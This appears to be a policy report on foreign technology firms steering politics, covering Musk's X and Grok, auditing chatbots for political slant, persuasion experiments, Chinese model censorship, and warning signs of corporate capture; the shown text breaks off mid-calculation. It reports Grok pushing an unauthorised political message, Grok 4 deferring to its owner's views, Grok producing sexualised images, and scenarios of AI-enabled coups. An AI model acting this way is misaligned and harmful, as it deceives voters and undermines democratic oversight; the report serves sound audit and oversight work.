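The evidence on Musk's endorsement of the AfD is much cruder and does not show that he changed the election result. Most polls put the party at 18 to 20 percent in December 2024 before his post, and at 20 to 22 percent by mid-January. It won 20.8 percent in February. A poll of 1,300 people has a margin of error of about two points for a party of this size, so a single poll could not distinguish the rise from chance. Several polls moved the same way, so a small rise is likely. But on the evening of Musk's post, a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people, and the country argued about immigration for weeks afterwards, which could also explain the rise. The AfD had also polled slightly higher a year earlier, before Musk endorsed it.

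### Free speech and control of the ranking

Supporters of Musk and Durov argue that owning a company doesn't remove a person's right to hold political views. Newspaper owners have long backed candidates, and, as Chenu pointed out, so do foreign politicians. An open endorsement is easier to judge than a hidden one. A French voter who dislikes American billionaires can hold Musk's support against Le Pen, and some probably will. A ban on such statements would give governments an easy way to silence foreign critics.

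This defence is strong for the posts themselves. Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner, said that Musk was entitled to his opinion, but that regulators had to make sure X's recommendations favoured no candidate. Rivals can see what a newspaper's owner has promoted because every reader gets the same front page, but each X user gets a different feed, and nobody outside the company can see them all. If Musk secretly ordered engineers to promote Le Pen, voters would mistake his preference for public enthusiasm. That would meet the definition of steering if it changed the result, whereas his endorsement would not.

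X can reply that it has published parts of its ranking code. The code helps researchers understand the general design, but it doesn't include all the data and settings that determine what a particular person sees. Musk's commitment to free speech is less consistent than he suggests. Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey just before the 2023 election there, and he said the alternative was for the government to slow down the whole site. He may have been right about that choice, but a host state should expect X's resistance to depend on what the company stands to lose.

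### What regulators and prosecutors have done

European authorities have acted mainly on what X's systems do, rather than on what Musk writes.

| Proceeding | Subject | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, €120 million fine | Blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | X has proposed remedies and is challenging the fine in court |
| European Commission, wider investigation | Ranking and Grok's images | Under way |
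| Paris judges | Alleged manipulation of the algorithm, misuse of data and Grok's output | Under way |

Regulators imposed the December 2025 fine after finding that X's blue checkmarks could mislead users about which accounts were genuine. That has little to do with the AfD, although the fine is often described as punishment for Musk's politics. On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to fix the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This happened to be the day Musk praised Le Pen. X still wants the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

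The investigation into how X ranks posts matters more for elections. In January 2025, shortly after the Weidel conversation, the Commission demanded internal documents about the recommendation system and told X to preserve records of future changes until the end of the year. Those records could show whether anyone gave the AfD special treatment.

The Paris investigators have stronger powers. French police searched X's office in February 2026, partly over claims that the platform had boosted far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges in May and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three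 companies under formal investigation. Being placed under formal investigation requires serious evidence but is not a conviction. Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the case politically motivated.

One of the prosecutors has made that reply easier. Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, used a book published in September to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). She may be right about the evidence, but a prosecutor who argues her case in print while judges are still considering it gives the suspect a reason to question her neutrality.

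### When one owner has the platform and the chatbot

Musk's companies also make Grok, the chatbot that El Salvador plans to use in its schools. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Wired article, reports that SpaceX bought xAI, which develops Grok and owns X, in February 2026. The same group therefore runs a social network, a chatbot and Starlink's satellites. Brazil had already treated X and Starlink as connected in 2024, when Moraes froze Starlink's local accounts to secure X's fines.

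Combining generative AI with a social network has already caused serious harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and the results spread on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that a social network's reach makes generative AI more dangerous. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X over the images in November 2026, which makes it harder to dismiss the European cases as hostility to an American company.

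The same reach could matter in an election. X users often ask Grok whether a post is true, so Grok's owner can influence both which claims they see and how they check them. X has said it is moving to a ranking system based on Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation to cover the change. Older ranking systems mostly predict what a user will click on. A language model can also interpret what a post means, so an engineer could instruct it in one sentence to demote criticism of a candidate, and fewer people would need to know than with an older system. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

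El Salvador raises a different concern, that an owner might praise a leader in return for business. *Beyond AfD* (2026), by GPAHE, an American group that campaigns against extremism, lists President Nayib Bukele among the leaders Musk has backed. Bukele's government also gave xAI the schools contract. The two men may simply like each other's ideas, and nothing public shows that Musk praised Bukele in return for the contract. An official could check by comparing the dates of Musk's posts with those of the negotiations, and by asking whether other suppliers had a chance to bid.

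Bias is also harder to notice in everyday use of a chatbot, because only the person who asked usually sees Grok's private answer about a candidate, whereas thousands of people can see and criticise a misleading post.

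## Measuring the political influence of foreign-built models

A voter's conversation with a chatbot is private, but an investigator can ask the chatbot the same question a hundred times and count how often it gives each answer. At least four mechanisms can make those answers misleading or one-sided, some of them without anyone at the company wanting to influence people.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who is responsible |
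|---|---|---|
| Slant from training | The model learned from text or human ratings that favour one view | Often nobody in particular |
| Imposed rules | The developer or its government decides what the model may say | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Deliberate persuasion | Someone instructs or trains the model to change people's minds | Whoever gave the instruction, possibly a customer |
| Repeated falsehoods | The model finds false material on the web and passes it on | Mainly whoever published it |

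A single answer can have several causes. A model that praises China's government may have learned to do so from state newspapers, or its developer may have trained it to comply with Chinese law. The most useful tests therefore change one thing at a time, such as the language of the prompt or the name of a city in it.

### Slanted answers from training

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's) with two established online voting guides. It gave the chatbots 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked for the three parties that best matched each, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance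 GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

The authority said the chatbots were not deliberately biased, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received about 30 percent of the recommendations and its left-wing opponents 25 percent. This supports the authority's view, since a firm that wanted to influence the election would hardly promote both. The advice was still bad for voters. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots rarely put first, later won about 30,000 more votes than the PVV, but nobody knows whether better advice would have increased its lead.

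A government may also object to an accurate answer. South Korea controls the small Dokdo islands, which Japan claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, but the South Korean government maintains that there is no dispute. Yew and colleagues report that this answer spurred Korean efforts to build models that reflect the country's own account of its history. South Korea may reasonably want such a model, but a Japanese official would consider its answers slanted. An auditor therefore has to decide what a neutral answer would be before calling another one biased. A model that called the islands Korean when asked in Korean and Japanese when asked in Japanese would be more worrying, because both publics would then think that an outsider agreed with them.

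*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (2026) reports that these models include the American GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Such models learn partly from state media, so a government can influence a foreign company's model without contacting the company. In a country with tightly controlled media, an official who finds that a foreign model describes the government favourably should consider this explanation first.

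Elon Musk's support for particular candidates makes xAI's products an obvious target for such tests. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. It used software to estimate whether each sentence seemed to be written by someone who supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of the Republicans and 53 percent of the Democrats.

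Grokipedia made the most conservative politicians, judged by their voting records, sound more conservative and the most liberal ones more liberal. This suggests another explanation for the apparent favouritism towards Republicans, perhaps that the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. The researchers also compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it hadn't. The first group's biographies had moved slightly further right, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed slight favouritism, though probably not strong favouritism.

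The study covers American politicians in Grokipedia, a public encyclopedia, so it doesn't show how Grok describes Chilean candidates in a private chat. A researcher in Santiago could repeat the study with Chilean politicians. That would be worthwhile even if few Chileans read Grokipedia, because other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

### Rules set by the developer or its government

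China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Developers must register a service before launching it to the public, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others less than 3 percent. Chinese models also gave some false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive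 subjects, which suggests that political rules rather than weaker technology caused most of it. Pan and Xu caution that this kind of comparison can't prove the cause, and the models they tested date from 2023 and 2025.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a better design to test newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned Beijing, Washington or an invented town. General caution can't explain a difference between such requests. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organising people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

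Comparing Chinese and American models directly gave much weaker evidence. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 percentage points more for political requests than for other harmful ones. But there were only eight models, and randomly shuffling the "Chinese" and "American" labels would produce a gap at least that large about 24 percent of the time. Leaving out two of the American models made the gap disappear. An official should therefore put more weight on tests that change one word than on rankings of refusal rates by country.

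Refusal rates also miss evasive answers. In Chinese, the models in this test were more likely to change the subject than to refuse outright. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, calls refusal "hard" censorship and evasion "soft" censorship.

A ministry that plans to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback needs to know whether its copy will have these restrictions. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts about 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China. The table shows how often five of the models complied.

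| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2 is Chinese too, so a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it. A filter on the company's own service blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China sent to Kimi K3. A ministry running its own copy of the model would avoid that filter, but Kimi K3 complied with only about a third of the roughly 145 requests that got through, so most of the restriction seems to be in the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also reports that the restrictions in an earlier DeepSeek model carried over to models trained to imitate it.

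These restrictions would probably make little difference to a Kenyan campaign about school fees, because in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models treated requests about foreign cities much like those about invented ones. The restrictions could matter in Paraguay, where recognition of Taiwan has been an election issue. Even there, they would be weak evidence that Beijing was trying to influence Paraguayans, because China's rules mainly serve to control politics at home.

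American developers also give their models political instructions. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company published the instructions but did not name the person. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. Users noticed within hours because the answers were out of place. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, it might have lasted for months.

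### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments on how much chatbots can change people's political views when instructed to do so. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had not had such a conversation.

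The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversation had a larger effect than a written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5.

The models' persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed them than on whether they had personal information about the participant. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information never added more than one point. Extra training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. A political party or an influence-for-hire firm could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

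About 30 percent of the factual claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of making so many claims.

Effects on support for candidates can be smaller. In an experiment in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effect was stronger among people who had opposed the candidate and when the chatbot discussed policy rather than personality. It exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts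 ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, which most voters had probably thought about less.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers found similar effects in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the right. The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, so this difference is another slant that nobody asked for.

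Since then, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has found that AI can be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. But persuasion may be much harder outside an experiment. Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them and still finished the conversation, whereas most people don't spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

A host state could test whether an ordinary chatbot, with no instructions to persuade, changes voters' minds. Researchers would randomly ask some volunteers to discuss the election with it and others to discuss cooking, and then ask both groups to rate a candidate from 0 to 100. Suppose they want to detect a 2-point shift and the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift (80 percent power), each group needs about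 2,450 people:

2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 2² = 2,450

Detecting a 2-point shift in ratings after a chatbot conversation takes about 2,450 people per group, and detecting a 1-point shift takes four times as many, about 9,800. If only a third of the 2-point shift remains after a month, detecting it takes about 22,000 per group. Researchers can save money by also collecting ratings before the conversation. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, about 880 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point shift. A test with 200 people that finds no shift is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has no effect.

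### False material from the web

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video online accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

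Google and Microsoft had no obvious reason to spread the accusation. Their chatbots more likely repeated it because of a data void, a period when false claims about a subject are online but reliable reports are not. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach the chatbots. But a voter who asked about the candidate got the accusation from a familiar American company, with no indication of its source.

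Chatbots often do better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes reporters asking chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected the false premise. Fact-checkers had probably already checked that claim, whereas the Talarico video was less than a day old.

A model can still fail to correct an older false claim if few people have written about it. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* describes a NewsGuard audit that asked Claude about a claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross a river into Hungary to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all the country's borders in four years. NewsGuard traced the claim to a Russian influence operation. The problem may be worse for small countries because fewer journalists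 write about them, particularly in languages with few readers.

An investigator can often identify this mechanism by opening the pages the chatbot cites and asking the question again with web search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from the web.

### An audit that others can repeat

An audit should begin months before an election, because a sudden change is easier to recognise when there are earlier results to compare it with.

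1. Write the questions first. About 60 is a manageable number, covering parties, candidates, disputed borders and laws that would affect the developer. Pair each with a similar question in which the developer has no interest. An auditor who asks for arguments against Chile's AI bill, for example, should also ask for arguments against a mining bill.

2. Translate the questions into every language that many voters use, and have native speakers check that they mean the same thing.

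3. Ask each question 100 times in random order, starting a new conversation each time. If half the answers favour one side, the margin of error is about 10 points. Halving it takes 400 runs.

4. Use new accounts without saved memories. In 3,000 trials with six models, Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, kept the questions and search results the same and varied what the model remembered about the user. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made the model 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to include that publisher among its first three sources. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media made it cite more right-wing sources. One voter's screenshot of a biased answer may therefore reflect that voter's own history.

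5. Compare several models, including at least one from another home state and one open-weight model stored on the auditor's own machine.

6. Record the date, the model's version and settings, and the full answer. Test the public app as well as the version sold to software developers, because the company may give them different instructions.

7. Have people from rival parties score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Software can do the first pass, but Koch and Posztos acknowledge that theirs could not tell describing a politician's views from supporting them.

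8. Repeat the audit every month, and every week as the election approaches.

With two languages and four models, each round produces 48,000 answers (60 × 2 × 4 × 100). At one cent each, the answers cost $480, so scoring them will probably cost more than generating them. Auditors should also try some longer conversations, because a slant may not show in the first reply. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tests models' political values in role-playing conversations with several turns.

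Suppose a model's answers favor the government in 30 of 100 cases one week and 50 of 100 the next. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. But the audit makes 480 such comparisons (60 × 2 × 4), so one or two will probably show a difference this large even if nothing has changed. The auditor should run the question again before accusing anyone.

If the difference persists, the auditor can check the other models' scores to help explain it. The stored open-weight model cannot have changed, so if its scores move too, the scorers are probably judging differently. If the scores of all the online models move in the same week, the most likely reason is a news event. If only one model's scores move, the auditor should look for an announced update and then ask the company what it changed. For Grok, the auditor can also compare the date of the shift with the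 dates of xAI's published instructions, although these don't reveal changes in training.

### From a slanted answer to votes

A slanted answer affects an election only if enough people change their vote because of it. Suppose a country has 5 million voters and 40 percent of them use a particular chatbot. If 10 percent of those users ask it about the election and 3 percent of those who ask switch to the party its answers favour, the chatbot moves 6,000 votes (5 million × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.03).

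Doubling any one of the three percentages doubles the result, so the input that is hardest to estimate matters most. The ranges below are illustrative, and each row changes one input while keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the chatbot | 40% | 30–50% | 4,500–7,500 |
| Users who ask about the election | 10% | 5–17% | 3,000–10,200 |
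| People who ask and then switch | 3% | 0.3–5% | 600–10,000 |

A survey can narrow the first two ranges. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in ten of 1,220 Dutch respondents said they were likely to ask an AI tool for voting advice. Among those under 35, the share was 17 percent. The paper puts this at 1.8 million citizens, but that figure appears to include children. A tenth of the roughly 13 million people who could vote would be 1.3 million, and some who said they were likely to ask will not have done so. The survey's tenth is a share of all respondents, not of chatbot users, so in the example above it would be 500,000 voters, and the estimate would rise to 15,000 votes.

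The switching rate is much harder to estimate, and the persuasion experiments don't measure it directly. A 3-point rise in a candidate's rating doesn't mean that 3 percent of people will change their vote. Someone whose rating of the candidate rises from 20 to 23 will almost certainly vote as before, and only people who were nearly undecided are likely to switch. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to ask participants after the election how they voted.

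The direction of the switches matters too. If 4,000 people switch to a party and 2,000 switch away from it, it gains a net 2,000 votes. But if all 6,000 leave the leading party for its closest rival, the gap between the two parties shrinks by 12,000 votes.

### What would show intent

A model's political slant or ability to persuade doesn't show that the company behind it tried to influence an election. The Dutch chatbots had a strong slant that served no obvious interest. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and that its share of accurate claims was more than 12 points lower. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, but nothing suggests it wanted to win political arguments. Even a large change after an update can therefore have an innocent explanation.

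A model can also favour its owner's views without being told to. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should follow the company's views because it had none of its own. That explanation is convenient for xAI, but it is plausible, since the model's training data would have included a lot of text linking Grok to Musk.

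The audit can show which cases to investigate further. A slant is more suspicious if it starts abruptly, appears in only one company's products and affects only a subject in which that company has an interest. If a chatbot became hostile to Chile's AI bill the week before a vote on it but remained balanced about the mining bill, Chilean officials would have good reason to demand an explanation.

Proof of intent would have to come from inside the company. The most useful records are the edit history of the model's instructions, the guidelines for the people who rate its answers, the examples used in training, and any internal tests of its political views. An instruction to favour a named candidate would be strong evidence, especially with a message showing who approved it. In the South African case, xAI's own statement establishes that someone deliberately changed Grok's political answers,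 but without that person's name and messages, it's unclear whether Musk or the company wanted the change.

As with fake accounts, officials should also warn the developer in writing, because a company that knowingly leaves a helpful slant in place becomes responsible for it, even if the slant began by accident.

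## Building and using a list of early warning signs

An abrupt change in a chatbot's answers is one of several signs that could alert an official to possible steering before anyone can prove it. The twelve signs below come from the conditions that made corporate intervention possible in the extractive era and from the channels that technology firms use now. Each has an innocent explanation that will usually be correct.

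### Twelve signs

| Sign | Where to look | Historical counterpart | Innocent explanation | First response | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign firm runs a core state function, and replacing it would take longer than the public can wait | Contracts, a one-day switch-off test | United Fruit's railway in Guatemala | It made the best offer | Set up and test a fallback | Published |
| The ministry or the firm withholds contract terms after signing | Procurement portal, auditor's requests | Anglo-Iranian's closed accounts | Trade secrets or security | Have the state auditor read the full text | New |
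| An official who dealt with the firm takes a job with it or its consultants | Applications for outside jobs | Neelie Kroes and Uber | Few experts, better pay | Check which decisions the official handled | Published |
| Officials meet the firm without recording it | Diaries, entry logs, lobbying register | Macron's early meetings with Uber | The rules don't require a record | Ask for messages and minutes | Published |
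| A law or rule changes to match an unusual request from the firm | Draft amendments, position papers | Uber's amendments in France | Officials agreed with the request | Find out who wrote the clause | Published |
| The firm threatens to withdraw a service while legislators debate a law that affects it | Letters, public statements | Union Minière's attempt to block copper sales in 1967 | The law would make the service unlawful or unprofitable | Publish the threat and prepare to switch | Published |
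| The home government threatens a penalty soon after the firm asks for it | Lobbying reports, trade filings | Canada's digital services tax | The government had its own reasons | Put requests and threats on one timeline | New |
| A named official or institution loses access while others keep it | Account and administrator logs | The ICC prosecutor's email | Sanctions law or a technical fault | Ask who gave the order | New |
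| The firm, its owner or its agents secretly pay politicians or news outlets | Campaign accounts, invoices | ITT's payments in 1970 | Lawful advertising or consultancy | Trace the money and tell the election authority | Published |
| Fake accounts start to support the firm's position | Platform data, independent monitoring | Uber's pseudonymous articles | A rival or local contractor paid for them | Save the posts and notify the platform | Published |
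| A model's answers change before an election on a subject that matters to its developer | Repeated audits | Bernays's press campaign for United Fruit | News or a routine update | Repeat the test and ask the developer | New |
| The government weakens a body that is investigating the deal | Budgets, appointments, new laws | South Africa's tax authority under Jacob Zuma | General spending cuts | Give copies of the records to parliament or a court | Published |

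The signs marked "published" adapt ideas that researchers use to study foreign influence or state capture. Those marked "new" are untested proposals.

Some of the published signs come from the China Index, in which the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab uses 99 indicators to score China's influence on other countries. The indicators cover exposure (such as dependence on trade), pressure and effect, according to The Diplomat's *Data Shows China's Coercive Diplomacy Isn't Working* (2023). Some concern threats of economic punishment to force or block a political decision, according to the news site Expediente Público. The sign about threats during a legislative debate applies the same idea to a company.

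Other signs come from research on state capture, in which a narrow group takes control of how a state makes policy. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) describes three targets: lawmaking, the implementation of laws through appointments and contracts, and the institutions that hold power to account. In Zuma's South Africa, the captors discredited the tax authority so that it would not investigate them, but the Public Protector, an independent watchdog, still produced the first rigorous account of the capture. The last sign in the table therefore matters even when a government has a plausible reason for a budget cut.

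The signs about jobs and rule changes follow the World Bank's *State Capture Analysis*, which looks for political connections, then favours to connected firms, then a difference in those firms' performance. The development organisation R4D points out that state capture can be legal because the captors rewrite the rules, so an official should not wait for someone to break the law.

A sign should be specific enough that two officials with the same documents would agree on whether it is present. One question in the China Index, for example, is whether scholars in a country have been denied Chinese visas after criticising China. Instead of "the firm is too close to the ministry", which is too vague, a list could include "an official who negotiated the contract joined the firm within two years".

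Researchers have begun to collect data that an official could use to track some signs. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) ran detection software on public documents from ten government-related sources. It found almost no AI writing in 2021, but statistically significant traces in four of the ten by 2026. This method could reveal AI use that contracts don't mention. It wouldn't identify the supplier or show that the work would stop without the AI, so it is only a starting point for measuring dependence.

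To check whether a firm's requests match its home government's threats, an official can start with the firm's published submissions to government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes one in which Google asked for federal law to override American states' laws on frontier models. A request about Californian law isn't a warning sign for another country, such as Chile, but it shows how specific these submissions can be.

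### What coup forecasts have achieved

Coups, like corporate steering, are rare and planned in secret, but political scientists have much more data on them. In Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, Andreas Beger and Michael Ward tested their forecasting method on 2010 to 2019, when there were 18 coup attempts. For a randomly chosen pair of country-years, one with an attempt and one without, the model gives the higher risk to the one with the attempt 81 percent of the time.

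That result doesn't show how many alarms would be false. A coup attempt occurred in only 1.2 percent of cases, so a forecaster who never predicted one would be right 98.8 percent of the time. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) therefore recommends judging forecasts of rare events by precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real events that set off an alarm). The coup model scored 0.047 on a measure that combines the two, about four times better than guessing. At that score, roughly 95 percent of its alarms would be false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for raising an alarm. A list of signs for corporate steering will probably do worse, because it rests on far fewer cases.

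Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows how a warning can be missed. Crisis Group's *How Do You Forecast a Coup?* reports that data from the political scientist Jay Ulfelder had put the risk at 2.5 percent. That estimate may have been accurate, since one in forty countries with that level of risk should have a coup attempt, but few officials would have acted on it. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* later calculated what another model would have forecast from earlier data, and ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for the risk of any coup attempt. An official using that ranking would have had to watch 26 countries to include Turkey, many of which had no coup attempt.

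The Good Authority forecasters trusted their ranking of countries more than their prediction of about five attempts in 2017, which they thought was probably too high. An official could likewise use the signs to decide which contracts to examine first, without taking the percentages literally.

Crisis Group, which sends analysts to countries at risk of conflict, argues that statistics miss tensions that people in the country can see, such as rivalries within an army. It has an interest in promoting fieldwork, but the point is sound. A procurement officer may know that a minister's adviser rewrote the tender, which no database would show. Crisis Group admits that even people with deep local knowledge often can't predict when a crisis will break out.

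A good warning sign also needs an explanation of why it comes before the event. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* uses data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024 and treats falling government revenue as a leading sign, because officers have a reason to want a new leader when the state can't pay them. The equivalent motive for an AI firm is a specific decision that would cost it a lot. If the firm faces no such decision, most of the twelve signs are probably routine business.

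### Where thresholds and indexes mislead

Simple thresholds can mislead as warning signs. *The Kremlin Playbook* (Conley, Mina and colleagues, 2016) compared Russian companies' economic weight in five European countries with the quality of those countries' institutions. It concluded that countries where this weight exceeded 12 percent of GDP were generally more vulnerable to Russian economic influence and capture. Bulgaria, at over 22 percent, fits this pattern. But Latvia was also above 12 percent and had resisted Russian political influence better in recent years, while Hungary and Slovakia were below 12 percent and at risk of political influence. Five countries are too few to establish a reliable threshold, and there is even less evidence for a rule such as "worry when one firm has more than 12 percent of the state's AI contracts".

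The China Index covers more countries. Its main result, which Wu (2026) reports in *Is Canada Ready for How Beijing Operates?*, is that across 101 countries, exposure has a correlation of 0.76 with alignment to Chinese positions, while pressure has almost none (−0.07). Wu, who runs Doublethink Lab, concludes that the most consequential influence looks like normal cooperation. If that is also true of AI firms, an official who waits for a threat will usually be too late. But governments that already agree with Beijing may sign more deals with it, which would produce the same correlation without any influence.

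In *How (not) to measure China's autocratic influence*, Pelke and Kinzelbach criticise how the index adds up its scores. Censorship counts as much as the mere availability of Chinese state media, and researchers can skip indicators when they have no data, which makes countries' totals hard to compare. Chile's score rose more than any other country's between 2022 and 2024, but its officials would need to see which indicators changed before drawing any conclusion.

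These criticisms also apply to the twelve signs. A total such as "four out of twelve" would give a secret payment to a candidate the same weight as an official's new job, and would make a country with poorly kept records look safe.

Researchers have no past cases of AI-enabled seizures of power to study. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two ways one could happen. A government could come to depend so heavily on advanced AI for critical operations that power passes to the company without anyone planning it. Or a small group could use AI to carry out a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. The second route would make any list of warning signs less useful because fewer people would know enough to leak the plan, and both the ITT and Uber cases came to light through internal documents.

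Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and he thinks each worsens the effects of the other. This is a reason to act early on signs of dependence, even when nobody suspects the supplier. It is also a reason not to count dependence and influence as separate evidence, since one can cause the other.

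The field is still very small. *The AI Power Disparity Index* says that no set of indicators yet exists for tracking shifts in power among those who develop and use AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says that it knows of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI-enabled concentrations of power, and that nobody yet knows what works.

### Combining two signs

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of government deals with foreign technology firms involve steering, and that an official who dealt with the firm later takes a job with it in 60 percent of those deals and 10 percent of the others.

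Of 10,000 deals, 200 involve steering, and 120 of those show the sign. The other 9,800 are innocent, but 980 of them show it too. So 1,100 deals show the sign, and 120 of those involve steering. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability of steering more than fivefold, from 2 percent to about 11 percent, but the firm is still probably innocent.

Suppose a rule also changes to match an unusual request from the firm, which happens in 50 percent of steering cases and 5 percent of others. If the two signs are independent, 60 of the 120 steering cases and 49 of the 980 innocent ones show both. The probability of steering rises to 55 percent (60 ÷ 109).

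The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. The odds of steering start at 2 to 98. The job multiplies them by 6 (60 ÷ 10) and the rule change by 10 (50 ÷ 5):

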